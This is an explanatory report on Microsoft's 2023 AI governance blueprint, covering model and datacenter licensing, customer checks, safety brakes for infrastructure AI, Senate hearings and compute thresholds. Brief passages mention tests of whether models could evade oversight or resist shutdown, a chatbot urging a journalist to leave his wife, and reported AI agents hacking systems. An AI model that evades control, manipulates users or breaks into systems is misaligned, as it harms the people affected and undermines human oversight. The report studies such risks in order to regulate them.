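# Microsoft's 2023 AI governance blueprint and its models for international AI institutions

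## Microsoft and the debate on AI regulation in spring 2023

On May 25, 2023, Microsoft published *Governing AI*, a policy paper by its vice chair and president, Brad Smith, that is usually called the blueprint. Smith proposed that governments license the most capable AI models and the datacenters that run them. Under this kind of licensing, an activity is illegal until the government permits it, and the government can attach conditions to the permission or withdraw it. Over the following year, the company discussed whether AI needed an international body like those for aviation, nuclear energy, particle physics and finance. By 2025, its emphasis had moved towards American competitiveness and infrastructure.

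Smith presented Microsoft's own policy, while outside specialists wrote studies of existing international institutions, which Microsoft commissioned and published in 2024. In October 2023, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out a separate plan for an international scientific panel. Its lead author, Mustafa Suleyman, did not work for Microsoft at the time.

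All of these proposals borrowed from older institutions, mainly four. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, which states enforce. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear material and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, which its member states fund jointly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate science for governments. It does no fundamental research of its own, as Suleyman and his co-author Eric Schmidt stressed in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023).

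### Smith, Suleyman and Schmidt

Smith had worked on AI ethics for some years before the blueprint. A book he co-wrote in 2019 has a chapter on the subject, and according to GeekWire he had discussed it with Biden administration officials and with Pope Francis. He also showed Microsoft's regulatory proposals to Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, who was drafting his own framework.

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google later bought. In 2023 he was chief executive of Inflection AI, a startup that had its own language model and a chatbot, Pi. He joined Microsoft on March 19, 2024, to head a new consumer division, Microsoft AI, as the company's chief executive told employees in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (Nadella, 2024). Bass (2024) reported in *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's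 co-founder* that Microsoft also hired most of Inflection's staff.

Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and Constellation Research's *Microsoft names Suleyman head of consumer AI, Microsoft AI* (2024) lists Microsoft among the lead investors. The best-known advocate of the scientific panel therefore ran a company Microsoft had invested in, though Microsoft did not propose the panel.

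Schmidt was chief executive and chairman of Google from 2001 to 2011, according to his congressional biography, *Eric Schmidt, SCSP Chair* (2023). When he took part in the international debate in 2023, he chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which he had founded in 2021. *Eric Schmidt*, his profile at Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI), describes the project as a nonprofit concerned with America's long-term competitiveness in AI and other technology.

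### Foundation models and datacenters

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on very broad data, so that a single model can summarize a speech, write computer code or find a passage in thousands of legal files. According to Smith, developers used to build a separate, smaller model for each task and train it on many labeled examples. GPT-4, which the San Francisco company OpenAI released in March 2023, is a foundation model. ChatGPT is an application that lets people use such models.

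Training sets the model's internal numbers. For a language model, a program runs text through the model, compares its prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions of pages. The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, which are stored as a file. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it again. Smith called the weights "crown jewels" and said they were trivially easy to move between countries, which was one of his reasons for thinking that national rules alone would not be enough.

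A cloud datacenter is a building full of networked computers whose owner rents out their use over the internet. AI work relies on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Training a large model requires the processors to exchange large amounts of data, so developers may prefer to do it at one site. The trained model can then run on less specialized equipment in many datacenters across several countries. Smith concluded that because nobody could build or run the most advanced models without large datacenters, the datacenters were a practical place to enforce the law. He used the term "highly capable models" only for the small group of frontier models that he wanted to be licensed.

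### Microsoft's commercial position

Microsoft owned many of those datacenters. It first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion and agreeing to supply computing power as part of the deal. It invested again in 2021, and in January 2023 it announced a third, "multibillion dollar" round without disclosing the amount, as DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023) noted. Under the January agreement, as Microsoft (2023) described it, Azure became the exclusive cloud provider for all of OpenAI's research and products. Microsoft would also build OpenAI's models into its own software and sell other businesses access to them, so it stood to earn from the models as an investor, a cloud provider and a seller.

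OpenAI trained GPT-4 in West Des Moines, Iowa, a city of 68,000 people, on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for OpenAI's exclusive use. The machine had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 GPUs when Microsoft announced it in 2020, and the company said it ranked among the world's five most powerful. Microsoft declined at the time to say where it was. *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft's water consumption* (O'Brien and Fingerhut, 2023) reports that Smith disclosed the location only in late May 2023. It also reports that Microsoft's datacenters there took in about 11.5 million gallons of water in July 2022, about 6% of the district's use that month. The local water utility had already written that it would consider further Microsoft projects only if they sharply reduced peak demand.

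Under the blueprint, Microsoft would have needed a license as an operator of such datacenters, and OpenAI, its most important partner, would have needed one as a developer. Both could have met the requirements more easily than most companies. Microsoft had nearly 350 employees working on responsible AI, and GeekWire pointed out that few rivals could match those resources, so licensing might shield established companies from competition. Smith's text partly addresses this concern by allowing developers to choose among several licensed cloud companies or qualify to run their own datacenters. This would help rivals with the money to build a datacenter more than those without it.

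### From GPT-4 to the blueprint

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing it before release. The Alignment Research Center, an outside nonprofit, checked whether GPT-4 and Claude, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, could evade human oversight or become hard to shut down, and concluded that neither was capable enough to do so. The result was reassuring about those two models but gave policymakers little information about their successors. Smith conceded that Microsoft had sometimes discovered the outer limits of a model's abilities only after giving it to users.

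On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met four chief executives at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. They discussed transparency, ways of checking that AI systems are safe, and protection against attackers, according to the White House (2023). The executives promised to keep talking to the administration. The law firm WilmerHale, in *White House Announces Initiatives to Promote "Responsible" AI Innovation* (2023), interpreted the officials' statements as showing openness to further regulation. However, Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules like those under way in Europe.

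Altman put licensing at the center of the debate on May 16, when he testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). When Senator John Kennedy asked for concrete reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself onto outside computers.

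A licensing law needs a threshold above which it applies. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest one to write would be an amount of training compute, though lawmakers would have to revise it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects would stay below the threshold.

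It is doubtful that this would have much affected the products OpenAI was already selling. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what licensing scheme could handle such a vast technology, Altman replied that he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do at the time. People in the field use that term for AI with roughly human ability across most kinds of work.

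IBM opposed a new agency. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, argued that government should regulate particular uses of AI through existing regulators, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She accepted that some tools might need a license. Hirono thought regulating by use would be difficult because a person can ask the same general-purpose system for a joke or for help with election fraud. Rules for each use will tend to arrive late if the danger lies in what the model can do for anyone who asks, but a license for the model adds little if the danger lies mainly in lending, hiring or elections. Much of the later argument over Smith's plan was about where the danger lies.

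The third witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI methods, supported an agency but distrusted the companies. He described OpenAI as "largely beholden to Microsoft." GeekWire reported that Microsoft's stake came up as an issue at the hearing. Marcus wanted developers to make a safety case to outside scientists before a wide release, as drug companies do. He also suggested a neutral international body like CERN to work on AI safety.

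Senator Dick Durbin then asked how an American agency could control AI that came from abroad. Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent and argued that the United States had leverage because AI developers everywhere depended on a narrow supply of advanced chips. Later in the hearing he said that a world organization was not necessary if some set of controls had global effect. Senator Christopher Coons brought up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had given governments a common account of the science even where they disagreed about policy. Three of the four institutional comparisons had therefore been made before Microsoft published its blueprint. Altman's tone later changed. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 he warned the Senate against ill-considered rules that would slow down American AI.

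Six days after the 2023 hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the nuclear comparison more specific in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). By superintelligence they meant future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence. They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts." Any project above a threshold of capability or computing resources would be subject to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking compute and energy use would help the authority find such projects.

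The founders imagined reaching this in stages, with companies first adopting parts of the regime voluntarily and individual countries then putting it into law. The authority would deal with existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to national governments. They did not explain how rival states would come to accept inspectors. Quartz pointed out that North Korea had expelled the IAEA's inspectors and left the agency in 1994, and that budget cuts had since made it hard for the agency to keep up with inspections.

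Three days later Smith presented the blueprint in Washington. In it he endorsed Altman's call for licensing and a new regulator, and he told the audience that AI would require a license, "like so much else in life."

The main documents from May 2023 to 2026 are:

- May 22, 2023: *Governance of superintelligence*
- May 25, 2023: *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*
- October 19, 2023: *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*
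- October 27, 2023: *Proposal for an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS): Summary*
- May 2024: *Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI*
- January 2025: *The Golden Opportunity for American AI*
- January 2026: *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure*

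## May 2023: the plan to license AI models and datacenters

Smith presented the blueprint to an audience that included members of Congress and civil society groups, as CNN (2023) reported. It has five points:

1. Build on government safety frameworks that already exist, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published four months earlier.
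2. Require safety brakes on AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid.
3. Write laws that match the technical structure of AI, with licenses for highly capable models and for the datacenters that run them.
4. Make AI more transparent, and give academics and nonprofits more access to it.
5. Set up partnerships between governments and companies to deal with the social problems that AI brings, such as faked videos.

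Parts of the plan needed no new law. Smith suggested an executive order requiring federal agencies, when buying AI for important decisions about the public, to use only vendors that declared they followed the NIST framework. Microsoft promised to follow the framework itself and to publish an annual report on how it managed AI. It also backed a public register of high-risk AI systems.

Licensing would need an act of Congress. In his speech, Smith called this part of the paper the most substantive. He also wrote that every part of the blueprint needed more discussion and development. That is true of the licensing plan, which is quite specific about what companies must do but gives few details about how the government would make licensing decisions.

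### Three layers and a new agency

An AI product usually involves several companies. If a bank builds an application on GPT-4, OpenAI has made the model, and Microsoft runs it in its datacenters and passes the bank's requests to it. The bank knows who its customers are and how it uses the answers, OpenAI can change how the model behaves, and Microsoft can keep intruders out of the datacenters. Smith wanted each company's duties to fit the part it controls, so he proposed different rules for three layers: applications, models and datacenters.

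Smith thought existing law was enough for most applications. A bank may not refuse someone a mortgage because of their race, whether a loan officer or a program makes the decision. He argued that companies can often test for this kind of harm only once they know how they will use a model. Existing regulators would therefore keep their current responsibilities and hire AI specialists. The Food and Drug Administration would still judge clinical trials, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would still judge aircraft designs, including when companies used AI.

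A new federal agency would license the models and oversee the datacenters. Smith did not say who would appoint its head, or whether it would belong to an existing department. He gave a little more detail in September 2023, when he testified to the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman in May. The U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), the official record of the September hearing, records that he asked for an independent agency but warned against moving everything there, including the approval of new drugs.

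By then he had also widened the plan. In May he had left applications to existing law, except those that control critical infrastructure. In September he supported a framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley and told them that the highest-risk applications should also need a license. This brought him somewhat closer to IBM's view that the danger of AI depends mainly on its use.

### The model license

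Smith left the exact threshold for highly capable models open and suggested training compute as a temporary measure. For a model above the threshold, his May paper and speech describe roughly this sequence:

1. **Notice:** The developer tells the agency before it starts a large training run.
2. **Risk assessment:** The developer looks for dangerous capabilities, and for breakthroughs that people need to understand better before going further.
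3. **Testing:** The developer's own staff and outside experts test the model extensively before release.
4. **Checkpoints:** The developer reviews the model at several points along the way.
5. **Decision:** The agency looks at the tests and at whether the model meets its safety requirements, and grants or refuses the license.
6. **Controlled release:** The developer limits who can use the model, and how, according to the remaining risk.
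7. **Monitoring:** The developer keeps checking that the safeguards work and that people can still control the model. It reports problems to the government.

Smith was vaguest about the checkpoints. He did not say what a developer would have to show at each one, or whether the agency could halt the work there. He was a little clearer about Microsoft's own testing. The company promised that before it released a high-risk system, a red team of experts from outside the product team would attack it to find its weaknesses.

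Smith's rule for controlled release is unusual because the limits would depend on both the model and how well users, regulators and others could manage the remaining risk. The limits on a model could therefore change over time. For example, a developer might first give a model that is good at finding software flaws to the companies that can fix them, and release it to everyone later. This seems sensible, but the agency would have to judge how prepared the rest of society was, which is much harder than reading test results.

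The blueprint also does not make clear whether a developer would need permission to train a model or only to release it. Smith wrote of a license "to develop or deploy" a model, but in his diagram of the system, the rules for models mention a license only for deployment, while the datacenter's license covers both training and deployment. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked him about this in September, Smith answered that it should mostly be a license to deploy, according to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee. A developer might also have to tell the agency when a training run began and ended.

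Smith compared this with aircraft. Boeing can build a new airliner, but United Airlines cannot fly it until the FAA has certified it as safe. The developer of a model would be in Boeing's position. A company adding the licensed model to its office software would not need a model license of its own.

On this reading, the agency would learn of a dangerous model early but would have no clear power to stop anyone from making it. This matters more for AI than for aircraft because a thief can copy an unlicensed model's weights and run it elsewhere, while an uncertified airliner in a hangar doesn't endanger passengers. Much of the protection during training would therefore have to come from datacenter security.

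The most important of Smith's three goals for the licensing system was to make developers meet safety and security objectives when they build and release highly capable models. He also wanted developers and the regulator to share information quickly, so that both could act on discoveries that affected safety. This would help because, as he had admitted, Microsoft sometimes learned what a model could do only after people began using it. The agency would also depend on the companies it regulated, since Smith expected them to help define both the licensing threshold and the requirements.

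The last goal was to give countries with similar aims a basis for cooperation. Requiring a license in one country does little good if someone can easily send the model's weights to a country that doesn't require one. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony for the September hearing, Smith (2023) described an arrangement in which an AI system evaluated as safe by one country would also qualify as safe in another. For this to work, countries would need license requirements similar enough that they could trust each other's decisions.

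### The datacenter license

A developer could avoid the rules by not telling the agency about a training run, so Smith wanted the government to license the datacenters too. He compared this to the rules for companies that run telephone networks and other critical infrastructure.

To get the license, an operator would have to meet technical standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly show that it complied with export controls. It would then have four continuing duties.

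The datacenter operator would have to protect the models from attackers with locks and secure software. Smith also wanted the operator, the developer and the regulator to keep sharing what they knew about current threats.

A datacenter operator would have to know who was using its computers in sensitive cases, and could help the regulator confirm that developers had the right licenses. One approach Smith suggested was for operators to report any use of compute large enough to look like a major training run, which the regulator could then investigate.

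Licensing would help to enforce export controls on chips and models. Smith gave senators an example in September, according to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's record. If the government had doubts about a country but still wanted it to use American technology, the government could let Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, send chips there, but only to a licensed datacenter run by a trusted company. That company would have to check its customers and block certain uses.

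Finally, it would need to be able to intervene if an AI system that controlled critical infrastructure went wrong.

For enforcement, the reporting duty is probably the most useful part of the plan, because the agency would hear about each large training run from both the developer and the datacenter operator. If an operator reported a run that no developer had disclosed, the agency would know to investigate. A developer could hide a run only by deceiving the operator or persuading it to break the law.

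This check works best when the two companies are independent of each other, and often they are not. Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and its cloud provider, and a developer that qualified to run its own datacenter would file both reports itself. In such cases the agency would need its own inspectors or measurements to verify the reports independently, and Smith proposed neither.

### Know your cloud, customers and content

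The know your customer (KYC) rule requires banks to verify who their customers are, estimate how risky each one is and watch their transactions for signs of crime. Smith extended it to AI as "KY3C", under which companies or the public should know the cloud, the customers and the content.

The developer must know the cloud where its model is trained and run. In practice, it would meet this duty by using licensed datacenters.

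Checking customers is closer to what banks do. The duty would apply only in certain cases, such as sensitive uses of a model, and Smith was unsure which company should have it. One passage of the blueprint gives it to whichever company deals directly with the customer, which could be the developer, the maker of the application or the cloud operator. Another passage mentions only the cloud operator. Smith acknowledged that somebody still had to decide which company would collect and keep the data. In his September testimony, he started with the cloud operator and added that developers and the operators of very sensitive applications might need to check customers too.

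The choice matters because these companies have different customers. If a criminal writes fraudulent letters with a small company's chatbot that runs in a Microsoft datacenter, Microsoft knows the small company, its customer, but may know nothing about the criminal. A rule for cloud operators alone would therefore make it easier to detect a suspicious company that rented a great deal of compute than a suspicious person with an ordinary account. Checking every user would solve this problem but considerably reduce privacy, and Smith conceded that the law would have to balance security against privacy.

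The public has a right to know when AI has produced or altered a video, an image or a recording. Smith suggested that the law could require companies that deploy AI to use watermarks or provenance data (information attached to a file about where it came from). Microsoft was about to add provenance data to images from two of its products. Text is harder to deal with. Smith told the senators that someone who used AI for a first draft might reasonably treat the result as their own, just as politicians do not announce which paragraphs their staff wrote.

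Smith also promoted the idea in Brussels a month after the blueprint, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, a broad law on AI. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, he noted that the act did not expressly require companies to know their customers, but he thought they would need to do so to meet its obligations.

### Safety brakes

A safety brake is a built-in way to stop or override an AI system that controls critical infrastructure. Smith took the idea from elevators. People were afraid of them until 1854, when the inventor Elisha Otis had himself lifted above a crowd in New York and cut the cable. His brake caught the platform. Building codes later required such brakes, and Smith wanted a similar law for AI.

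He suggested starting with AI systems that meet four criteria:

- They make decisions or take actions that affect large networked systems.
- They process or direct physical inputs and outputs.
- They operate autonomously or partly autonomously.
- They could cause large-scale physical, economic or environmental harm.

A system would have to meet all four, which would exclude most of the AI a power company might use, such as office software or a program that answers customers' questions. The government would decide which systems were on the list. In September, Smith said that relatively few AI systems had this much control over anything critical, but that lawmakers should write the rules before more did.

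Every brake would need to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or shut down the system if it behaved in unintended ways. The blueprint is inconsistent about who has to build the brake. Its summary assigns the work to the system's operators, while the longer chapter assigns it to the developers. The September testimony clarifies that developers would build the brake into the system, and the organizations that use the system would test the brake regularly and prove that they could operate it.

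The datacenter would also have a brake, in case the one in the application failed. In his speech, Smith gave the example of a power company, which must be able to slow a model down or turn it off if something goes wrong. The datacenter should be able to do the same. The plan would therefore allow AI systems that control designated infrastructure to run only in licensed datacenters.

The comparison with elevators is only partly helpful. A stopped elevator is safe, but a power grid must still match supply and demand from second to second after its controller shuts down, so people or simpler software must be ready to take over. Kahn (2023), in the Fortune article *Microsoft*, described the brakes as a way to return a system quickly to human control, which is closer to what a grid would need. This is more demanding than an off switch, because the power company would have to keep enough trained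 staff for a job they rarely did. Another weakness is that the operator of the datacenter's brake can see the computers but not necessarily the state of the grid, and may not know whether it is safe to switch anything off. Smith did expect the power company, the datacenter and the regulator to coordinate closely.

He also considered whether a more capable AI system could get around its brakes. He answered that GPT-4 and Claude had passed the outside tests for this, and that the model license would help governments stay ahead of later systems. So the brakes would depend on the license. If the agency's tests missed a model's ability to evade control, a brake designed for weaker models might not stop it.

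### An example with three companies

Three invented companies can illustrate how the parts of the plan work together. Alder develops AI models, Basin rents out computers in its datacenters, and Corvale runs a regional power grid.

Alder plans to train a model on 10,000 GPUs rented from Basin for 90 days, and it gives the agency advance notice. Basin cannot read Alder's training data, but it knows how many chips Alder is using and for how long. If each chip averages 100 trillion operations a second, together they perform 10^18 operations a second. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the whole run takes about 7.8 × 10^24 operations. Basin can calculate this total itself and report it to the agency, which compares it with Alder's notice. If the total is above the threshold, Alder has to assess the risks, have the model tested and get a license before release.

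Corvale then wants to use the model to balance electricity supply and demand, and to let it open and close switches without a person's approval each time. This system meets all four criteria for a safety brake. Whoever turns the model into a grid controller, whether Alder, Corvale or a contractor, has to build in the brake. Corvale has to test the brake and run the controller in a licensed datacenter. It chooses Basin's.

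| Company | License it needs | What it reports or proves | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, the developer | A model license before release | Planned training runs, test results, and problems after release | It can delay or limit the release of the model |
| Basin, the compute provider | A datacenter license | Large uses of compute, and threats to security | It can stop the controller inside the datacenter |
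| Corvale, the grid operator | None under the May 2023 plan, unless it runs its own datacenter | Tests showing that people can control the system | It can slow the controller down or turn it off |

Suppose the controller starts cutting power to neighborhoods for no good reason. The built-in brake should detect this and disengage the model. If it does not, Corvale's engineers can turn the model off, and if their controls fail, Basin can stop it in the datacenter. The agency's control is slower. It can refuse Alder a license and presumably withdraw one later, although Smith did not describe how. He also did not say whether the agency could order Basin to stop the controller during an emergency, or who would be responsible if Basin stopped it wrongly and caused a blackout.

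The blueprint would also allow Corvale to run the controller in its own datacenter if it qualified for the license. Corvale would then operate both brakes. Even if the brakes were separate equipment, the same managers would decide when to use them, and one attack on the company might disable both. Smith called the datacenter brake a separate layer of protection, which it clearly is when another company operates it. For companies that operate both brakes, the law would have to specify how separate they must be.

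Corvale might also train Alder's model further on its own records to teach it how the grid behaves. The blueprint does not say whether Alder's license would still cover the changed model. It requires a review of how an advanced model will work in a particular product, and that review would probably catch most of the problems in this case. For less critical products, it is unclear whether the license would cover a changed model.

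### What the plan leaves open

Smith said existing regulators would need money and staff for AI, but he did not say who would pay for the new agency, and he proposed no budget or license fee. License fees would spare taxpayers, and Microsoft or OpenAI could easily afford them, but a startup with one model would find it harder. Public funding would avoid this problem, but the agency would have to compete with the companies it regulated for the same few AI experts while paying only the salaries Congress allowed.

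Smith set no time limit for decisions either. In his speech, he said only that licensing had to "move forward quickly" so that it did not slow innovation. In September, he suggested that common industry standards, national regulation and some international coordination would together help prevent delays. His own comparison was with aircraft, but certifying a new airliner normally takes years. If the agency repeated the developer's months of testing instead of reviewing the results, a model could be out of date before it was licensed.

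Openly released weights are a larger problem, because several license conditions assume that the developer keeps control of the model. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot limit who uses them, check the customers or switch the model off. Kahn pointed this out on the day Smith presented the blueprint, and concluded that open-source developers would probably be unable to meet the KYC rules. Kahn also mentioned the startup Together, which had proposed training large models on unused computers around the world, including people's laptops. Such a network would bypass the licensed datacenters.

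Taken literally, the plan would prohibit the open release of any model above the threshold. Smith never said he wanted this, and in September he described the issue as a conundrum. At a U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, he gave the example of an academic who makes a small open model that does only four things well, one of which could help someone create a dangerous virus. Such a model might need safety controls even though it used far less compute than GPT-4. Smith said Microsoft was trying to build protections into its datacenters so that open models could run there safely. Those protections would not cover copies run elsewhere. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the same hearing that even very large models would fit on a big USB drive. In his written testimony, Smith listed the effect on open-source models among the details Congress still had to consider.

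The grounds for refusing a license are the least detailed part of the plan. Developers would have to look for dangerous capabilities, but Smith did not say how dangerous a model could be and still pass. If tests showed that a model gave a beginner some help with making a weapon, the agency could refuse the license, limit the release or decide that the information was already available elsewhere, all of which would be consistent with the blueprint. The FAA can judge a new aircraft against detailed published standards, so a company that fails can see what it has to fix. In 2023 nobody had comparable standards for highly capable models, and Smith did not propose a way to appeal a refusal. More than three years later, he complained of a similar gap in actual policy. After the Trump administration restricted access to two of the most advanced models, he told Fortune (2026) that the United States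 had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and that businesses could not plan under it.

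## The dispute over licensing and what governments adopted

Congress did not require licenses for AI models in 2023. Three years later, senators were still negotiating over looser versions of the idea. The governments that had passed laws by then mostly required developers to report on their models, but not to get permission before releasing them.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

The most direct response to the calls for licensing came from Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, the two senators who led the subcommittee that had heard Altman testify. On September 8, 2023, they announced a five-paragraph outline for an AI law. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces the full text.

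Under the framework, an independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Developers would have to register information about their models and maintain programs for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would limit the industry's influence over its staff. By naming GPT-4, the senators signaled that they wanted to license models already on sale, whereas Altman had wanted licenses only for much more capable ones.

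The framework went further than Smith's May plan on liability. It would let people harmed by AI sue the companies, and the companies could not use Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, as a defense. Smith agreed that AI needed something different from Section 230.

But the framework had no license for datacenters, which was half of Smith's system. It did include "safety brakes," by which the senators meant telling people when AI was making a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review. Smith used the term for shutting down a system that controls a power grid. In his written testimony, he praised the framework for recognizing the need for safety brakes and then described his own, so someone reading only the testimony would think the two sides agreed more than they did.

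Smith endorsed the framework in person on September 12. According to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he told Blumenthal that licensing was "indispensable" in certain high-risk scenarios but would not deal with every problem. He compared licensing to a driver's license. He also urged the senators to add more about how government could use AI to serve the public.

Hawley was more interested in what Microsoft would do before a law compelled it. He asked Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat, from 13, and reminded him that the chatbot had urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Smith replied that Microsoft had fixed the fault by the next day. He would not commit to a higher age, saying that a chatbot could help an eighth grader with algebra. When Hawley asked why parents should trust the company, Smith said he was not asking for trust, and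 that this was the reason for a licensing obligation, which Hawley pointed out did not yet exist.

Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of the year. Senator John Kennedy thought Congress was nowhere near ready to write a well-designed law and would probably take "baby steps." He preferred his own short bill, which would give consumers the right to know when AI had generated what they were seeing and who owned the AI.

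### Arguments against licensing

CyberScoop's *Microsoft urges lawmakers to adopt new guidelines for responsible AI* reported in May 2023 that critics of Microsoft and OpenAI thought licensing could hurt startups. Microsoft might have benefited in two ways. As a developer and OpenAI's partner, it could spread the cost of compliance over a very large business. As a cloud provider, it could sell space in licensed datacenters to developers who were required to use them. William Dally of Nvidia told the September hearing that academics and entrepreneurs with a good idea should not face "huge barriers." Nvidia had its own interest in keeping barriers low, since more developers would mean more customers for its chips.

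Smith's plan already let developers choose among licensed datacenters, and he told senators that a license should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could have one. The better reply is that a high threshold would exempt startups, because only companies that could afford a very expensive training run would need a license.

Self-interest also does not fully explain the proposal. Google was as well established as Microsoft and could just as easily have paid for compliance, but a week before the blueprint it recommended relying on existing regulators. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) noted that Google wanted these regulators to report on gaps in the law, which might lead to a new agency later. Google also asked for protection from antitrust law when leading developers worked together on safety research. Large companies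 evidently disagreed about which rules would suit them. A licensing law could still protect incumbents whatever its supporters intended, and the extent of that protection would depend largely on the threshold.

Dally, an executive at the chip company Nvidia, argued that the United States could not control openly released models. Researchers had already published the algorithms and many of the models. He thought no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development, so people who could not create models in America would create them elsewhere. Altman, by contrast, had told the same subcommittee in May that the narrow supply of advanced chips gave the United States leverage. If Dally was right, a license would stop American researchers from releasing models but would not reduce the number of dangerous models.

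The best reply is that nobody can take back a model's weights after publishing them, so a government that wants to check an open model has to do it before release. This is a good reason to examine the few most capable American models, but doing so would not address foreign ones. Smith thought cooperation among like-minded governments was more realistic than global governance, at least in the first years, but such cooperation would leave out China.

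A third group of objections concerned the lack of a standard. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, was open to an agency that licensed AI software but argued that someone would first have to define the key elements of such a system. One reply is that a license can depend on a company's procedures. An agency can check whether a developer tested its model and reported incidents, even if nobody has agreed on what counts as a pass. All the conditions in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework concerned procedures.

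Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University and the third witness in September, distrusted this approach. He called audits, assessments and certifications necessary but said companies used them to reduce the law to checking boxes. He wanted lawmakers to make companies liable for harmful designs, impose duties of loyalty and care, and ban some practices outright, such as emotion recognition. His criticism seems right about a license that any company could get with good paperwork. A license that required meeting a set standard would protect the public better, but in 2023 nobody knew how to write one, so lawmakers realistically had to choose between adopting a weak license soon and waiting much longer for a strong one.

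Dally also argued that the danger depends on how people use a model. An error in a system that chooses a medical procedure could kill someone, while an error in one that controls a building's temperature would waste some power. IBM had said much the same in May. Dally added that a program can do no harm if its output is not connected to anything harmful, so critical applications should always have a person in between. He dismissed an uncontrollable general AI as science fiction.

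Ossoff's questions showed the limits of this approach. He described a model that could help a fairly unsophisticated person make a biological weapon. That person would not apply for a license or follow rules on use, so a regulator could realistically reach only the companies that made or distributed the model.

Events in 2026 weakened Dally's argument further. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September about "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public websites and systems. An agent that breaks into someone else's computer has made a connection that nobody approved. Dally is still right about mortgages and thermostats, where licensing the underlying model would add little.

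### Compute thresholds

Ossoff asked Smith which models a law should cover and pointed out that a threshold could be defined in two ways. It could cover only the most powerful models at any given moment, or every model above a fixed level of capability. The first group stays small, but a dangerous model drops out of it as soon as enough better ones appear. The second grows as more developers reach the same level. Smith's "highly capable models" were a small group at the frontier, which fits the first definition, but his concern about dangerous capabilities fits the second.

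In the blueprint, Smith wanted a threshold based on capabilities to replace his temporary compute threshold "in short order." Like Altman, he expected algorithms to become more efficient, and he added that new kinds of models might break the link between compute and capability altogether.

The attraction of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. For a language model, the usual formula is:

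C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training data. To predict one token, the computer performs about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more operations per parameter.

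Take a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) and 15 trillion tokens of training data (1.5 × 10^13):

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A model trained with well over 10^25 but well under 10^26 floating-point operations would have exceeded the threshold in the EU's AI Act but not the one in the US executive order of October 2023. Its developer would have had extra duties in Europe but nothing to report under the American threshold.

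Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N in the formula is the number used. Developers continue training after the main run, for example by rewarding a model for good answers, and the law has to specify whether this additional training counts.

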